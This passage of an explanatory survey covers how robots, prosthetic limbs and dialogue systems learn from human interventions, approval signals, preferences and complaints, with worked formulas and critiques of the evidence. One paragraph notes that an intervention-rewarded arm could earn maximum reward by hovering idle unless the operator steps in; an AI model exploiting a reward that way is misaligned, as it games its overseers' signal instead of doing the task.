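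Flipping an object needed demonstrations but no corrections, and the Jenga task didn't use corrections either. A Jenga attempt lasted at most two seconds, far too short for anyone to step in usefully, and the robot learned the task from 30 demonstrations and about 75 minutes of practice. In both tasks the robot mainly has to refine one fast movement. Each attempt shows how well that movement went, and a takeover halfway through would only spoil the attempt.

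Behaviour cloning, which copies human demonstrations, succeeded in only 47% of flipping attempts with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. Reinforcement learning using the same kind of demonstrations succeeded in every attempt, so for this task they were valuable as a starting point for the search.

The ablation may also overstate the value of corrections. IBRL, another method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, reached 75% on the memory card with 200 demonstrations and no corrections, so the gain on that task depends partly on the choice of algorithm. The case for corrections remains strong on the dashboard, where IBRL scored 0%.

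The comparison also doesn't hold the operator's effort constant, and the version with corrections may well have taken more of a person's time. Recording 200 demonstrations of inserting a memory card, at up to ten seconds each, takes about half an hour. The version with corrections needed about three minutes of demonstrations, but the operator also had to supervise for up to an hour and a half.

The researchers also didn't test how much the operator's skill matters. They call the recorded Jenga demonstrations expert ones, and their advice on when to intervene seems to come from long practice. Someone new to the SpaceMouse might make worse corrections and time them poorly. A robot that learns from consequences should tolerate clumsy movements better than one that copies them, but it still needs the operator to get it out of situations it can't handle.

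### The decision to step in as a reward

Recognising a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid the situation.

Reinforcement Learning from Intervention Feedback bases the reward on human interruptions. The robot's last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. No classifier or formula defines the task. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a step that leads to an interruption five steps later has a value of −0.9⁵, or about −0.59, if the robot carries on as before. The penalty therefore also lowers the value of the earlier decisions that led to the interruption. The best possible total is 0, which means that nobody had to step in.

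The person can still steer the robot for a while after taking over, and the robot learns from those movements too. But it judges them by whether they lead to more interruptions, rather than assuming they are right.

Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with artificial experts of varying ability. Each expert had a policy for acting and a separate value function for judging the robot. If its own action looked better than the robot's by more than a set margin, it intervened with high probability, typically 95%. Otherwise it intervened only rarely. This can represent a person who handles the controls badly but knows what good handling looks like. On the scale used here, 100 is the score of a reference expert:

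| Task | Expert's own score | Intervention reward | Intervention reward, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

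The walking robot scored 103 with an expert who scored only 20, which imitation could hardly achieve. When the same expert intervened at random moments, the robot scored 19, so the useful information was evidently in the timing of the interventions. Hopping is a partial exception, since random interventions still produced an average score of 75, although results varied widely between runs.

However, the simulated judges knew a great deal about the task. They decided when to step in using value functions trained by reinforcement learning on the real reward, so the experiment replaced an explicit reward with judges that had already learned from it. When Luo and colleagues made these judgements less accurate, the robots performed worse.

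They also proved a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Apart from an error term that both methods share, the limit for imitation depends on how well the expert acts. The limit for intervention rewards depends on either that or the expert's standard of judgement, whichever is better. If the best policy scores 100, the expert scores 20 and the expert judges by the standards of a policy that scores 90, the limit before adding the error term is 80 for imitation and 10 for intervention rewards. But the proof assumes that the expert would never interrupt their own way of acting, which is an awkward assumption for a method aimed at people who can see that their own movements are poor.

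With help from a human operator, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance. After 20 minutes, including resets and pauses, it succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. A formula for an unfolded cloth would be hard to write, but people could specify the task without much effort.

The method requires people to step in for every kind of failure. An arm that hovers above the table earns the maximum reward, 0, unless the operator interrupts it for doing nothing. If the operator gets tired and lets mistakes pass, the robot learns that they are acceptable. HIL-SERL, which Luo and some of the same researchers developed the following year, takes its reward from the classifier and uses takeovers only as experience, so a lapse of attention can slow learning but doesn't change what counts as success.

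### Coffee, laundry and cardboard boxes

HIL-SERL starts each skill with a policy that has had no training on it. A newer approach starts with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot's movements. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained such a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then used a method called RECAP to make it better at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

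RECAP repeats three steps:

1. Robots attempt the task and people label each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, or a very low value if the attempt is likely to fail.
3. The main model trains on all the data, with a label that tells it whether each action improved the robot's prospects.

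The labels come from the advantage, the measure that COACH uses for human praise. Every step costs 1, so a state with 1,000 steps to go has a value of −1,000. Suppose the robot acts for 50 steps and the prediction drops to 900 steps to go. The advantage is

−50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50

because the robot saved 50 steps compared with what the network expected. If it spills the coffee beans and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. RECAP marks an action as positive if its advantage is above a threshold, which usually lets through about 40% of the robot's own actions. The model receives the label as text. When the robot works on its own, the text always asks for a positive action.

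This lets the robot learn from failed attempts without copying them. However, RECAP marks every human correction as positive regardless of the predictions, on the assumption that experts correct well. Unlike in HIL-SERL, the robot therefore can't learn that a correction was a detour. Yet Amin and colleagues say that experts can't guarantee consistent quality and that taking over disrupts the task. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. The robot has to learn finer points, such as speed, from practice.

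RECAP more than doubled how many times per hour the robots made espresso and folded varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rate, compared with the same model after it had learned from demonstrations of the task. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These are the company's own measurements, but the tasks are much longer and less predictable than inserting a memory card.

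The gains don't show how much the corrections contributed. For espresso, the robots collected 414 attempts alone and 429 with corrections, but Amin and colleagues didn't train a version without the corrections. They did leave corrections out when the robots folded only T-shirts and shorts, and two rounds of 300 attempts each still increased the number of items folded per hour by 50%. The robot was already nearly as fast as the experts, so an expert would have struggled to improve on it.

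In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of RECAP. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any intervention data, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. Until that discrepancy is resolved, the results from the task with both T-shirts and shorts are better evidence that practice alone can improve a good policy.

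Box assembly took longer to improve, with output per hour dropping after the first round and then rising to twice the original rate after the second. Each round included 360 attempts with corrections, in addition to those the robots made alone. At this scale, a company needs a team to supervise the robots, put the materials back and label the results.

### The operator's hours

Training all twelve HIL-SERL skills took just under 24 hours. For most of that time, an operator had to be ready to intervene, even though the interventions became shorter and rarer. The operator's labour therefore fell less than the intervention rate did as the system learned.

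For five of the skills, a person also had to put the parts back after each attempt. The timing belt task took 108,000 steps of practice over six hours. Each attempt could last at most 200 steps, so there were at least 540 attempts, and someone had to reset the belt at least once every 40 seconds on average. A machine that reset the parts might save more of the operator's time than a better learning algorithm.

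One way to reduce the burden of corrections is to learn more from each of them, as E2HiL does by choosing which samples to train on. But needing fewer interventions saves little labour if someone still has to watch the whole time.

The other is to replace the operator with a program, as Liu and colleagues did with AutoSERL. They identified three situations in which HIL-SERL's operators typically step in: the arm hovers around one spot, keeps moving away from its target because its value estimates are wrong, or is about to hit an obstacle. A recorded demonstration contains enough information to deal with all three.

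AutoSERL compares the position of the robot's hand with a short section of the demonstration, which moves forward as the attempt goes on. If the hand is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point of that section, and that point lies ahead, the program guides the hand back. If the arm makes no progress near the target for 20 steps, the program moves it to a safe position and replays the part of the demonstration where contact begins. Once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten interventions in one attempt, the program stops helping so that the robot can learn to do better than the demonstration.

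Liu and colleagues also compared AutoSERL with SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, which uses demonstrations but no corrections. After eight minutes of training to insert a plug, SERL with 20 demonstrations succeeded in none of 50 trials, while AutoSERL with one demonstration succeeded in all 50. The results were the same for hanging up a coat hanger after 33 minutes of training. AutoSERL made up for much of the missing human supervision, as it had in the comparison with live operators.

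On these tasks, corrections evidently helped mostly by returning the robot to a path that someone had already shown it. Such corrections are easy to automate when the robot holds one object and brings it to one target, as it did in all six tasks. The starting positions also stayed the same in this comparison, which made a single path more useful. A program that follows one recorded path would probably not be enough for a timing belt, which bends differently on each attempt and requires two arms to respond together.

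A classifier like HIL-SERL's could probably also replace the person who labels AutoSERL's attempts, after five minutes of examples.

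## Artificial limbs that adapt to their wearers

The right movement for an artificial arm is the one its wearer wants at that moment, and the wearer has very few signals for requesting it. Inserting a memory card into its slot, by contrast, has a fixed goal that is the same for every user.

A myoelectric arm uses electrodes on the skin to detect the electrical activity of muscles in the remaining part of the limb, and turns it into motor commands. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) shows an artificial arm with more than 20 separate movements. But the more of an arm someone has lost, the more joints the device has to replace and the fewer muscles remain to control them.

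Commercial prosthetic arms usually let the wearer control one joint at a time. To switch to the next joint on a fixed list, the wearer gives a separate signal, such as tensing another muscle. In *Between Instruction and Reward*, Pilarski and Sutton name unintuitive control as one of the main reasons people give up on their prostheses.

Alternatively, engineers can record the wearer's muscle signals during known movements and train a program to recognise the patterns. But these patterns change. Wright and Lock, in *Adaptive EMG Pattern Recognition Reduces Frequency and Improves Quality of At-home Prosthesis*, list shifting electrodes, tired muscles and changes in limb position among the causes. *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment* (2024) notes that good results on recorded signals don't guarantee good control when a person uses the device.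 To address this, it trains a controller on labelled examples and then improves it by reinforcement learning.

### Training an arm with two keys

A wearer may also want a movement that nobody planned for. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) give the example of zipping up a new backpack, which even a clinic may find hard to translate into settings. They wanted wearers to be able to teach the arm such movements by approving or disapproving of what it does.

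Their method is an actor-critic, like the one behind COACH, but the program keeps its own critic and treats a person's key presses as the reward. For each joint, the actor holds a preferred speed, μ, and a spread, σ, which sets how far it strays from that speed when it tries things out. It draws an action a from a bell curve with these values. The critic then calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In simplified form, the actor makes two corrections:

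μ ← μ + α × δ × (a − μ)

σ ← σ + α × δ × [((a − μ)/σ)² − 1]

Suppose μ is 100, σ is 50 and the arm tries a speed of 120. The term in square brackets is then 0.4² − 1 = −0.84. If the result is better than expected, δ is positive, so the preferred speed moves towards 120 and the spread shrinks. If the result is worse than expected, δ is negative, so the preferred speed moves away from 120 and the spread grows. When the arm's usual movements stop earning approval, it therefore varies them more, which suits a wearer whose needs change. But careless feedback from a trainer can have the same effect and spoil a policy that worked.

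To test this, Pilarski and colleagues recorded one able-bodied person's biceps, triceps and wrist muscles while the person reached, relaxed and pulled back the arm every ten seconds. They made two recordings of about five minutes each on different days, one for training and one for testing. A simulated arm had to turn these signals into matching movements of its elbow and wrist. A person watched the simulated arm on a screen, with the correct position superimposed, and could press one key to give a reward of 0.5 or another to give −0.5.

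The training covered each joint separately before combining them, which made it shorter and easier for the person. It ran for 300,000 steps and took less than ten minutes of the person's time. On both recordings, the joints stayed close to their targets for most of the test.

In another experiment, an automatic rule gave the arm a reward whenever both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target. That arm also learned the task, in an experiment that ran for 750,000 steps. Pilarski and colleagues fixed the length of each experiment in advance and didn't measure how soon either arm became good enough, so we can't conclude from the step counts that the person taught the task more than twice as fast.

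The human-trained arm tended to settle slightly above or below the displayed position. Pilarski and colleagues attribute this to the trainer's choices and see it as an advantage, since wearers could train an arm to suit their own preferences. But in this experiment the screen showed the trainer the correct position, so a consistent offset may just have been an error of judgement. The muscle recordings also couldn't change in response to the arm. Real wearers would adjust their signals as they learned how the arm reacts, which could make the arm's task easier or harder.

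### Giving commands and feedback at once

A wearer who trains an artificial arm while using it must control it and teach it at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, tried this with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot's right elbow bent and straightened on a fixed schedule, and its left elbow had to learn to copy it. The participant, a healthy 28-year-old man, wore an armband that measured his muscle activity. He tensed and relaxed his wrist in time with the right elbow, and the left elbow learned from the armband's signal.

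The study compared rewards from a program, from the man's key presses, and from both together. Learning from key presses alone gave the worst results. Adding them to a simple automatic reward seemed to help, but demanded more of the man's attention. With only one participant, the study can't show whether other people would find the extra effort worthwhile.

Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, repeated the task with 13 people and a simulated Nao. Each person took part in three conditions: controlling the robot with their muscles, giving feedback while a program supplied the muscle signal, and doing both. Each run had 10,400 steps and lasted a little over five minutes.

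The robot's final error didn't differ significantly between the conditions, so there is no sign that the feedback improved its performance. People may have had little to add, because the automatic reward already measured how far the elbow was from its target. They tended to give less feedback when they also had to control the robot, and several said that concentrating on both was difficult. The quality of the muscle signals didn't differ significantly between the conditions either, although some participants did worse when they had both jobs.

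They also gave less feedback while the target was moving and more when it was still. This probably suited the algorithm. People took about two-thirds of a second to react to a movement, or roughly 20 of the robot's steps. TAMER corrects for such delays by assigning approval to earlier actions, but this program spread each key press forward in time. Its memory of recent actions faded to 30% with every step, so after 20 steps almost nothing remained, and a late key press mostly rewarded whatever the elbow was doing when the press arrived. That was also what the person had been judging if the elbow was holding still, but often not if it was in the middle of a movement.

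How far forward to spread the feedback can matter a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users Through Interaction* (2017), Mathewson and Pilarski replaced the person with a program and varied how often it gave feedback, how often the feedback was right and how slowly each signal faded. The average error was 0.22 radians (about 13 degrees) without feedback, 0.12 with the best combination of settings and 0.38 with the worst.

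Surprisingly, the feedback was correct only 60% of the time in the best combination but 90% of the time in the worst. How quickly the signals faded may explain this. In the best combination, half of each signal carried over to the next step, so it counted about twice in total. In the worst, 90% carried over, so each signal counted about ten times, and an eighth of it remained 20 steps later, when the elbow might be doing something else. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the best result comes from seven runs and the worst from four, with widely varying errors.

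### Predicting the next joint

A wearer already reveals a lot by using an artificial arm. Pilarski and Sutton describe a skilled user without an amputation who operated a table-mounted robot arm by switching between its hand, wrist, elbow and shoulder. The user spent about half of the 20.7-minute task switching. Most everyday movements follow some routine, so an arm might learn to offer the right joint first.

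In adaptive switching, the arm predicts how much the wearer will soon use each joint. It does this with a general value function, which works like the value of a state but adds up some other signal instead of reward. For the elbow, the prediction is the expected value of

x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …

where x₁ is the elbow's activity at the next step, x₂ its activity at the step after that, and so on. The arm corrects its prediction at every step, much as Q-learning corrects its estimates. It takes into account the positions of its joints and 28 other readings from its sensors and the wearer's muscles.

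Suppose γ is 0.9 and an active joint counts as 1. If the elbow will be idle for five steps and then move for ten, its prediction should be about 3.8. If the wrist will be idle for 20 steps and then move for ten, its prediction should be about 0.8. When the wearer asks to switch joints, the arm therefore offers the elbow before the wrist. If the wearer wanted the wrist, they switch again, and their use of the wrist corrects the prediction.

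This implicit feedback is convenient because correcting the arm takes no more effort than switching does on an ordinary one. The arm uses reinforcement learning only to make predictions and leaves the decisions to the wearer, so it isn't maximising a reward that it could exploit.

After learning, the joint the user wanted came first in 70% of switches. Using recorded data after the session, Pilarski and Sutton estimated that this order would reduce switching time by 16% compared with a list designed by an expert, and by 14% compared with the best possible fixed list. The saving over the expert's list is 1.7 minutes, or about 8% of the whole task. Even perfect predictions would have left about seven minutes of switching, because the user still had to signal every change.

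Edwards, Dawson and colleagues (2016), in *Application of real-time machine learning to myoelectric prosthesis control*, tested adaptive switching in live use. One amputee and one person without an amputation did a simple task with a robot arm, and three able-bodied people did a more complex one. On both tasks, adaptive switching reduced the number of switches and the time spent switching.

To remove the remaining delay, the arm has to switch automatically. In the master's thesis *Adaptive and Autonomous Switching*, Edwards (2016) found that an arm that did this reduced the number of switches its user had to make, but its predictions still weren't accurate enough. After a wrong suggestion, the wearer has to send one more muscle signal, but an arm that switches at the wrong moment may bend the elbow when the wearer meant to open the hand. Giving the user feedback significantly improved the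 results.

### Communicative capital

An ordinary switching signal means "next joint on the list". On an arm with adaptive switching, the same signal gradually comes to mean something closer to "the joint I usually want at this point", so the wearer can express more with the same muscles.

Pilarski and colleagues use the term communicative capital for resources like this, which a person and a machine build up as they work together, and compare it to a language. They also propose that engineers think of an artificial limb as an agent with goals, and they describe several steps towards that. A simple limb always turns the same signal into the same movement. A more capable limb adapts to its wearer, and an even more capable one has a goal, such as gaining the wearer's approval. At the most advanced step, the limb and the wearer each treat the other as something that learns and has its own goals.

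They expect the two to achieve more together as each becomes better at this. They illustrate this with a rising curve, but the curve has no units, and they present the idea as a hypothesis that researchers still have to test. A plausible objection is that an expert's fixed list is also a kind of shared language, and because it never changes, someone who uses it for years can learn it by heart and switch without looking. An arm that keeps reordering the list takes that ability away.

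Facial expressions are a more ambitious example. In *Beyond Clever Hans*, Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah (2017) takes the idea from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Clever Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and a psychologist found that he stopped when he saw the questioner relax. The horse had learned what a tense face meant without being told, because stopping at the right moment earned him a reward.

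Veeriah's program learns in a similar way to choose a grip for a simulated artificial hand. It receives the user's face and the state of the task as input, and the user occasionally gives it an explicit reward. If the user tends to frown shortly before giving a negative reward, the program learns to predict little reward when the user frowns. It can then change its grip before the user gives the negative reward. Because the program learns what each expression means from its own user, people who show annoyance differently don't have to change their expressions to use it.

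This approach did better than a conventional one on difficult and changing tasks, and what the program learned about a face carried over to other tasks. Alonso adapted the method to thumbs-up and thumbs-down gestures and reported that a simulated arm learned much faster than with explicit rewards alone. Those results are preliminary, and switching to gestures loses part of the benefit. Unlike a frown, which takes no effort, a thumbs-up is deliberate and needs a free hand, which someone with one artificial hand may be using to hold the object.

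### A knee that learns while its wearer walks

The wearer of a powered knee doesn't have to signal anything. In *Online Reinforcement Learning Control for the Personalization of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2019) had a program adjust the knee while the wearer walked on a treadmill.

The knee behaves like a spring with a brake. Its motor produces a turning force of

stiffness × (resting angle − current angle) − damping × speed of rotation

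For example, with a stiffness of 2 newton-metres per degree, a knee bent 10 degrees past its resting angle pushes back with 20 newton-metres, minus any reduction from damping. During a stride, the knee bends and straightens slightly while the foot is on the ground, then bends and straightens again as the leg swings forward. Each of these four phases has its own stiffness, damping and resting angle, which makes twelve settings. A clinician who adjusts them by hand has to watch the person walk, change a setting and watch again.

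The learning program works in much the same way. It compares the knee's motion with a target in each phase and learns which changes to the three settings bring the two closer. It was tested on one able-bodied person, who wore the device with an adapter, and one amputee. On average, it reached the target in 300 strides, or about ten minutes of walking. It did better when it started a new session with what it had already learned from the same person.

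For an artificial limb, the wearer's body is the environment. The same twelve settings produce different motion depending on the wearer's weight and whether they swing the hip to make up for a stiff knee. If the knee starts to bend more easily, the wearer may stop swinging the hip, and the settings that suited the old gait may be wrong for the new one.

In a later study, *Toward Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance by Reinforcement Learning Control* (2022), Li, Wen and colleagues reduced the tuning time by making better use of earlier data. They also found that a learned tuning policy could work for other people and other walking tasks, so clinics could do much of the learning before a patient arrives. This suggests that the rule for correcting a knee's motion is partly the same for everyone, even if the final settings differ.

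### Whether wearers like the target

The knee program learns how to reach a target motion, but the researchers choose the target. This is another example of the specification problem, because the program will still work towards that motion, and the measured error will still fall, even if the person who has to walk on the knee all day dislikes it.

One alternative is to take the target from the wearer's body. In *Reinforcement Learning Impedance Control of a Robotic Prosthesis to Coordinate With Human Intact Knee Motion* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the artificial knee imitated the wearer's other knee. This makes the target specific to the wearer and lets it change with their walking. But the method isn't available to people who have lost both legs, and a symmetrical walk isn't necessarily comfortable.

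In *A Novel Framework to Facilitate User Preferred Tuning for a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, Alili, Nalam and colleagues (2023) let wearers choose the knee motion they liked through a simple interface. A learning program then found the twelve settings that produced that motion. This division of labour is sensible because wearers can tell how a knee feels, but few could work out which of the twelve settings to change.

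When the wearers later walked with different settings without knowing which was which, they consistently recognised the one they had preferred. Yet a preliminary analysis found no clear difference between their gait with preferred settings and with settings based on typical walking. If that holds up in larger studies, a program can't learn wearers' preferences by measuring their gait, and someone will have to keep asking them.

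A device with only a few settings may not need a learning program. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022), 24 people without disabilities adjusted the strength and timing of the push from powered ankle braces themselves, and they could find their preferred settings repeatedly. Manual adjustment is simpler than any method the knee researchers tried, and adaptive limbs should have to outperform it before anyone calls learning necessary.

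### An exoskeleton that practised without people

*Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, published in *Nature* by Shuzhen Luo, Hao Su and colleagues (2024), describes a motorised hip brace that helps able-bodied people move. Its controller was trained without people. It used reinforcement learning to learn how to help a computer model of the body and its muscles walk, run and climb stairs.

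The controller then ran on a real brace without further training, so nobody had to spend hours on a treadmill while a program tested settings on them. The brace reduced the energy people used by 24.3% when walking, 13.1% when running and 15.4% when climbing stairs.

This is strong evidence that a device can be useful without learning from its wearer. The simulated body did learn to move by imitating recordings of human movement, but people had to provide those recordings only once.

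The result depends on a goal that nearly everyone shares, moving with less effort, and on bodies similar enough for one model to represent them. Amputees are harder to model because their remaining muscles differ, and so does the fit between the limb and the prosthetic socket. Simulation also can't reveal that someone would accept more effort for a knee that feels safer on stairs. Still, most of the training could happen in simulation before the device reaches its wearer, who would then only have to express preferences like that one.

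### How few amputees have taken part

The experiments with real people involved very small groups:

| Study | Device | Participants | Known amputees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilarski and colleagues, 2011 | Simulated elbow and wrist | 1 | 0 |
| Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016 | Robot elbow | 1 | 0 |
| Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017 | Simulated robot elbow | 13 | 0 |
| Pilarski and Sutton | Table-mounted arm | 1 | 0 |
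| Edwards and colleagues, 2016 | Robot arm | 2 on one task, 3 on another | 1 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2019 | Powered knee | 2 | 1 |

Small samples are common in research on artificial arms. *The implementation of artificial intelligence in upper extremity surgery*, a review from 2025, covers 16 studies of prostheses that use machine learning. One study had 15 participants and another had 30, none of them amputees. A third had ten participants without amputations and one with an amputation. In a fourth, a single person who had lost an arm above the elbow used a pattern-recognition arm for a year, and their use of the arm and skill with it both improved.

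A study of one person can be informative if it measures that person many times under different conditions. *Simultaneous assessment and training of an upper-limb amputee using incremental machine-learning-based myocontrol* (Nowak, Bongers and colleagues, 2023) is a single-case study of this kind. This design can show whether a method works for one wearer, but the argument for personal adaptation is about differences between wearers. Researchers could test for those differences with perhaps ten amputees by letting a limb learn from each person and then swapping the learned settings between them without telling them. If people did just as well with a stranger's settings as with their own, the learning would have produced settings that work well in general, not ones adapted to the wearer.

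## Dialogue systems that learn from the people they talk to

People can tell a dialogue system what they want in words, whereas someone with an artificial arm has only a few muscles to control it with. They will often repeat themselves when the system gets it wrong. Researchers have tried to train dialogue systems on such reactions for more than twenty years, first with telephone services that did a single job and later with general assistants such as ChatGPT.

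### A telephone guide to New Jersey

Around 2000, researchers at AT&T built NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. Callers had to tell it the type of activity, town and time of day they wanted. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes how the system learned the best way to ask for these details.

The main difficulty was speech recognition. An open question such as "How may I help you?" lets the caller give all three details at once, but the recogniser has to handle almost any sentence. If the system asks only for a town, it can limit recognition to town names, which is more reliable but makes the call longer. Checking each detail with the caller prevents mistakes but also takes time. When one caller asked for a historic site in Stanhope and the recogniser returned "zoo", the system asked eight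 more questions and still missed the town.

The designers described each moment of a call by seven features, such as the detail the system was working on and the recogniser's confidence level. This gave 62 states. The system had a choice between two sensible actions in 42 of them, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

To collect data, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls with set tasks, while the system chose at random in those 42 states. Nobody could test trillions of policies in 311 calls, but each call gave some information about every decision in it. The researchers counted how often each action led to each next state, and calculated the value of every action from

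Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the average immediate reward, P is the share of times that action a in state s led to state s′, and Σ sums over all possible next states. Suppose that checking the town leads to a state worth 0.5 in 80% of cases and to one worth −0.5 in the other 20%, so checking is worth 0.3. If moving on without checking leads to the first state in only 60% of cases and to the second in the rest, it is worth 0.1, so the system should check.

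The only reward came at the end of the call. It was 1 if the system searched its database for exactly the activity, town and time in the caller's task, and −1 otherwise. Under the best policy by this measure, the system began with an open question, asked more restrictive ones if it had to ask again, and mostly checked details when the speech recogniser's confidence was low.

Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to the improved system. The share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64%, a rise just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). A measure that gave credit for partly correct searches improved by a statistically significant amount.

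Random choices are a weak baseline, however. Singh and colleagues also compared the learned policy with five hand-designed ones, using the training calls that happened to follow each policy. The learned policy averaged a reward of 0.67 over 12 such calls, while the best hand-designed policy, which asked open questions and always checked the answers, averaged 0.27 over 11. But the learning program had picked its policy because it did well in those training calls, and in the 124 new calls the learned policy also averaged 0.27. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a program can beat a sensible designer, though it is good evidence that one can find a workable policy from a few hundred calls.

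Callers didn't like the new system any better, as their willingness to use the system regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 on a scale of 1 to 5, a difference that could easily be chance. The change in task completion also seemed to depend on experience. The completion rate rose from 46% to 69% on each person's last four tasks. It fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though that fall wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps people first had to learn how to answer an open question.

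NJFun could calculate its reward only because the researchers had assigned the tasks. In normal use, only the caller knows what they wanted, so the system would have to ask them whether the call succeeded.

### Asking for a rating only when in doubt

Asking every caller to rate the call works badly. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) write in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that real users often don't want to prolong a call to rate it. Paid callers will rate every call, but they make mistakes. In one example, a caller who has to find a restaurant and get its phone number and address forgets about the address and reports success after hearing the phone number.

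Earlier researchers dealt with this by discarding every call in which the caller's rating didn't match the assigned task. That wasted many calls, and it doesn't work when there is no assigned task.

Su and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict the caller's rating, and asked for a rating only when the model was uncertain. Their system gave information about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge, England. After each call, a neural network summarised the conversation in 64 numbers, and the reward model used them to estimate the probability of success:

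Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Φ converts a score into a probability using the bell curve, μ is the model's estimate of how well the call went, and σ² is its uncertainty about that estimate. With μ at 1.5 and σ² at 3, the probability is 77%. Once the model has data from more calls of this kind and σ² has fallen to 0.2, the same estimate gives 91%. After the first 50 calls, the system asked for a rating when the probability was between 15% and 85%, and otherwise used its own prediction. Each call earned 20 points if it succeeded and lost 1 point per turn.

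The model also allowed for random mistakes in the ratings, so that one careless answer couldn't change its predictions much. The researchers compared the result with three other ways of calculating the reward. These are the success rates that callers reported late in training:

| Source of the reward | Success in calls 400 to 500 | Success in calls 500 to 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that agree with the assigned task | 85.0% | not run |
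| A model trained on simulated callers | 89.0% | not run |
| Every caller's rating | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Ratings only when in doubt | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The last three methods did about equally well up to call 500. After that, the system that asked for ratings selectively did significantly better than the one that treated every rating as correct, presumably because its model could disregard careless ratings. It needed only about 150 ratings in each run of 850 calls.

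The saving has some less obvious drawbacks. The network that summarised the calls had already learned from 8,565 earlier conversations, though nobody had to rate those. The reward model also missed many failures. When the model was confident enough about a call, the system didn't ask the caller for a rating. Callers considered 204 of these calls failures, but the model classified about half of the 204 as successes, and the system couldn't detect these errors without the callers' ratings.

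The simulated callers did well without ratings from live callers, but someone has to build a realistic simulator first. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) also does without ratings. A reward model predicts the quality of each reply, and the system improves by reinforcement learning on unlabelled conversations. With just 30 real conversations, the improved system did significantly better than the alternatives on automatic tests of four tasks.

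These systems all did narrow tasks in which success was fairly well defined. But a person who asks a general assistant for a poem or a business plan may have no definite standard until they see the first attempt.

### Turning a complaint into a lesson

Users of general assistants often explain what they would like changed, but satisfied users tend to leave without saying so. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of users' messages were renewed attempts at the same task with some form of feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were renewed attempts with feedback.

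The 26.5% probably overstates how often people were dissatisfied. GPT-4o sorted the messages by comparing each one with the user's first request, without seeing the answer in between. One user asked what wearing a hood signified in a fictional world, then asked how its social classes saw the custom. The second question counted as feedback, but the user may have been happy with the first answer and wanted to know more.

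Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. In its first version, it turns a complaint into a pair of answers:

1. A user asks for 20 summer-camp themes and gets a list that begins with nature and outdoor adventure.
2. The user asks for 20 more and adds "make them creative".
3. A language model rewrites the original list in light of this message.
4. The rewritten list becomes the better answer to the original request, and the first list becomes the worse one.

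The assistant then learns to prefer the better answer before anyone complains. Nobody has to rate or compare anything.

The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, works without a separate reward model for this step. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the difference between two rewards with

β × [ln(better answer's probability now / before) − ln(worse answer's probability now / before)]

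"Before" refers to the model at the start of training, and β is a constant that limits how far the model moves from that starting point. At the start both ratios are 1 and the difference is 0, so the formula gives the better answer a 50% chance of winning. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, with β at 0.1, the difference is 0.14 and the chance is 53.5%. Training keeps raising the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, but more weakly as the chance approaches 100%.

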